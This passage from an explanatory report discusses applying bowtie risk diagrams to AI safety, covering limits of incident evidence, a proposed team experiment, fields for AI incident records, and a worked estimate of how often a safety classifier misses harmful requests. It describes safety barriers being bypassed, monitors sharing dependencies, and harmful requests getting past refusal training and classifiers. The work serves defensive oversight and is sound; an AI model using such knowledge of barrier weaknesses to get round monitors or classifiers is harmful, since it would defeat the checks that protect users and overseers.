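- Passengers had crushed phones in their seats, and the model found no barrier against this.

Five safety professionals rated the results an average of 4.2 out of 5 for new insight into how well barriers worked, but only 3.4 each for accuracy and for reducing their workload. These are opinions from a small group, although the ice buckets and the crushed phones are good examples of what a team can learn by comparing its diagram with real events.

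The reports cannot provide a probability of failure on demand (PFD). When X-ray screening finds a battery, someone may write a report, but when it misses one and nothing happens, nobody knows. Screening would therefore look good even if it missed half the batteries. A report that a scanner found a forbidden battery in a suitcase may also omit an earlier failure, that the warnings at check-in did not stop the passenger from packing it there.

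### Has anyone compared results with and without bowties?

None of this work compares accidents or decisions with and without bowties, so the case for the method rests on experience and plausible argument. The study of instruments left in patients comes closer, but it compared the findings of two methods and did not measure patient outcomes.

Testing directly whether bowties prevent major accidents would be very difficult because such accidents are rare. Suppose a site without bowties has one every 1,000 years on average, and bowties halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 47,000 years of operation in each group, such as 1,000 sites for 47 years. They would also have to rule out better management at the sites with bowties as the reason for the difference.

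An experiment on decisions would be more practical. Researchers could give 40 teams the same description of an AI system with ten planted weaknesses, such as two monitors that depend on one login service. Half the teams, chosen at random, would draw a bowtie, and the others would use a checklist for the same amount of time. The researchers would count the weaknesses each team found and the false alarms it raised. This would separate the effect of the diagram from that of a long discussion, though it would not prove that bowties prevent accidents.

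### What AI incident reports would have to record

Better incident records could show whether the barriers in an AI bowtie work, though not whether drawing the bowtie helped. Ricketts recommends short reports that give the consequence first, then the barriers and their effectiveness, and then the suspected cause. He also suggests training the people who write the reports, because the format works only if they know about bowties and have a basic idea of what a barrier is.

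AI companies would have to collect much of this information before anything went wrong. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* warns that information about the events leading up to a serious incident is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten by the time the company learns of the incident. Below is a suggested list of what to keep.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The threat and the path it took | Shows which barriers should have acted |
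| Every barrier on that path, with its result: worked, failed, bypassed, switched off, not reached or unknown | Keeps a barrier that nobody tested from counting as a success |
| The time of detection, decision and action | Shows which step failed |
| The versions of the model and its safeguards | Keeps results for an old version separate |
| The number of attempts by the same user or agent | Separates one persistent attacker from many weak ones |
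| Any cause that affected several barriers | Provides evidence about independence |
| The total number of demands on each barrier, including those it met | Makes it possible to calculate a PFD |

The times matter because a general entry such as "monitoring failed" can be misleading. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, one alert worked but staff let the test continue.

The total number of demands is the hardest figure to obtain, because a company does not know about the harmful requests its classifier missed. It can estimate their number by reviewing a random sample of the conversations the classifier allowed. Suppose that in one month a classifier blocks 1,700 requests that reviewers confirm as harmful, and outsiders report another 40 that got through. On those figures, the PFD is 40 / 1,740, or 2.3%.

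The company then reviews 100,000 of the 10 million conversations it allowed and finds three harmful ones. This suggests about 300 misses in total, so the PFD is 300 / 2,000, or 15%. With only three cases in the sample, the 95% interval for the PFD runs from about 4% to 34%. The company would need a larger sample before relying on this estimate, but the estimate is much higher than the one from counting complaints.

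Records of near misses are also necessary, because they show barriers that worked. Under the EU Code, a near miss can lead a company to reassess its safety framework, and reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Staff who expect blame for near misses will probably report fewer of them. Without those reports, the remaining barriers would look worse than they are, and the weaknesses that the near misses revealed would stay hidden.

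Even complete records would not show how a later barrier would have handled a request that an earlier one stopped. If the model refuses to answer, the output classifier receives only a harmless refusal, and its result is "not reached". Only requests that get past the refusal training provide evidence of whether the two barriers fail together.
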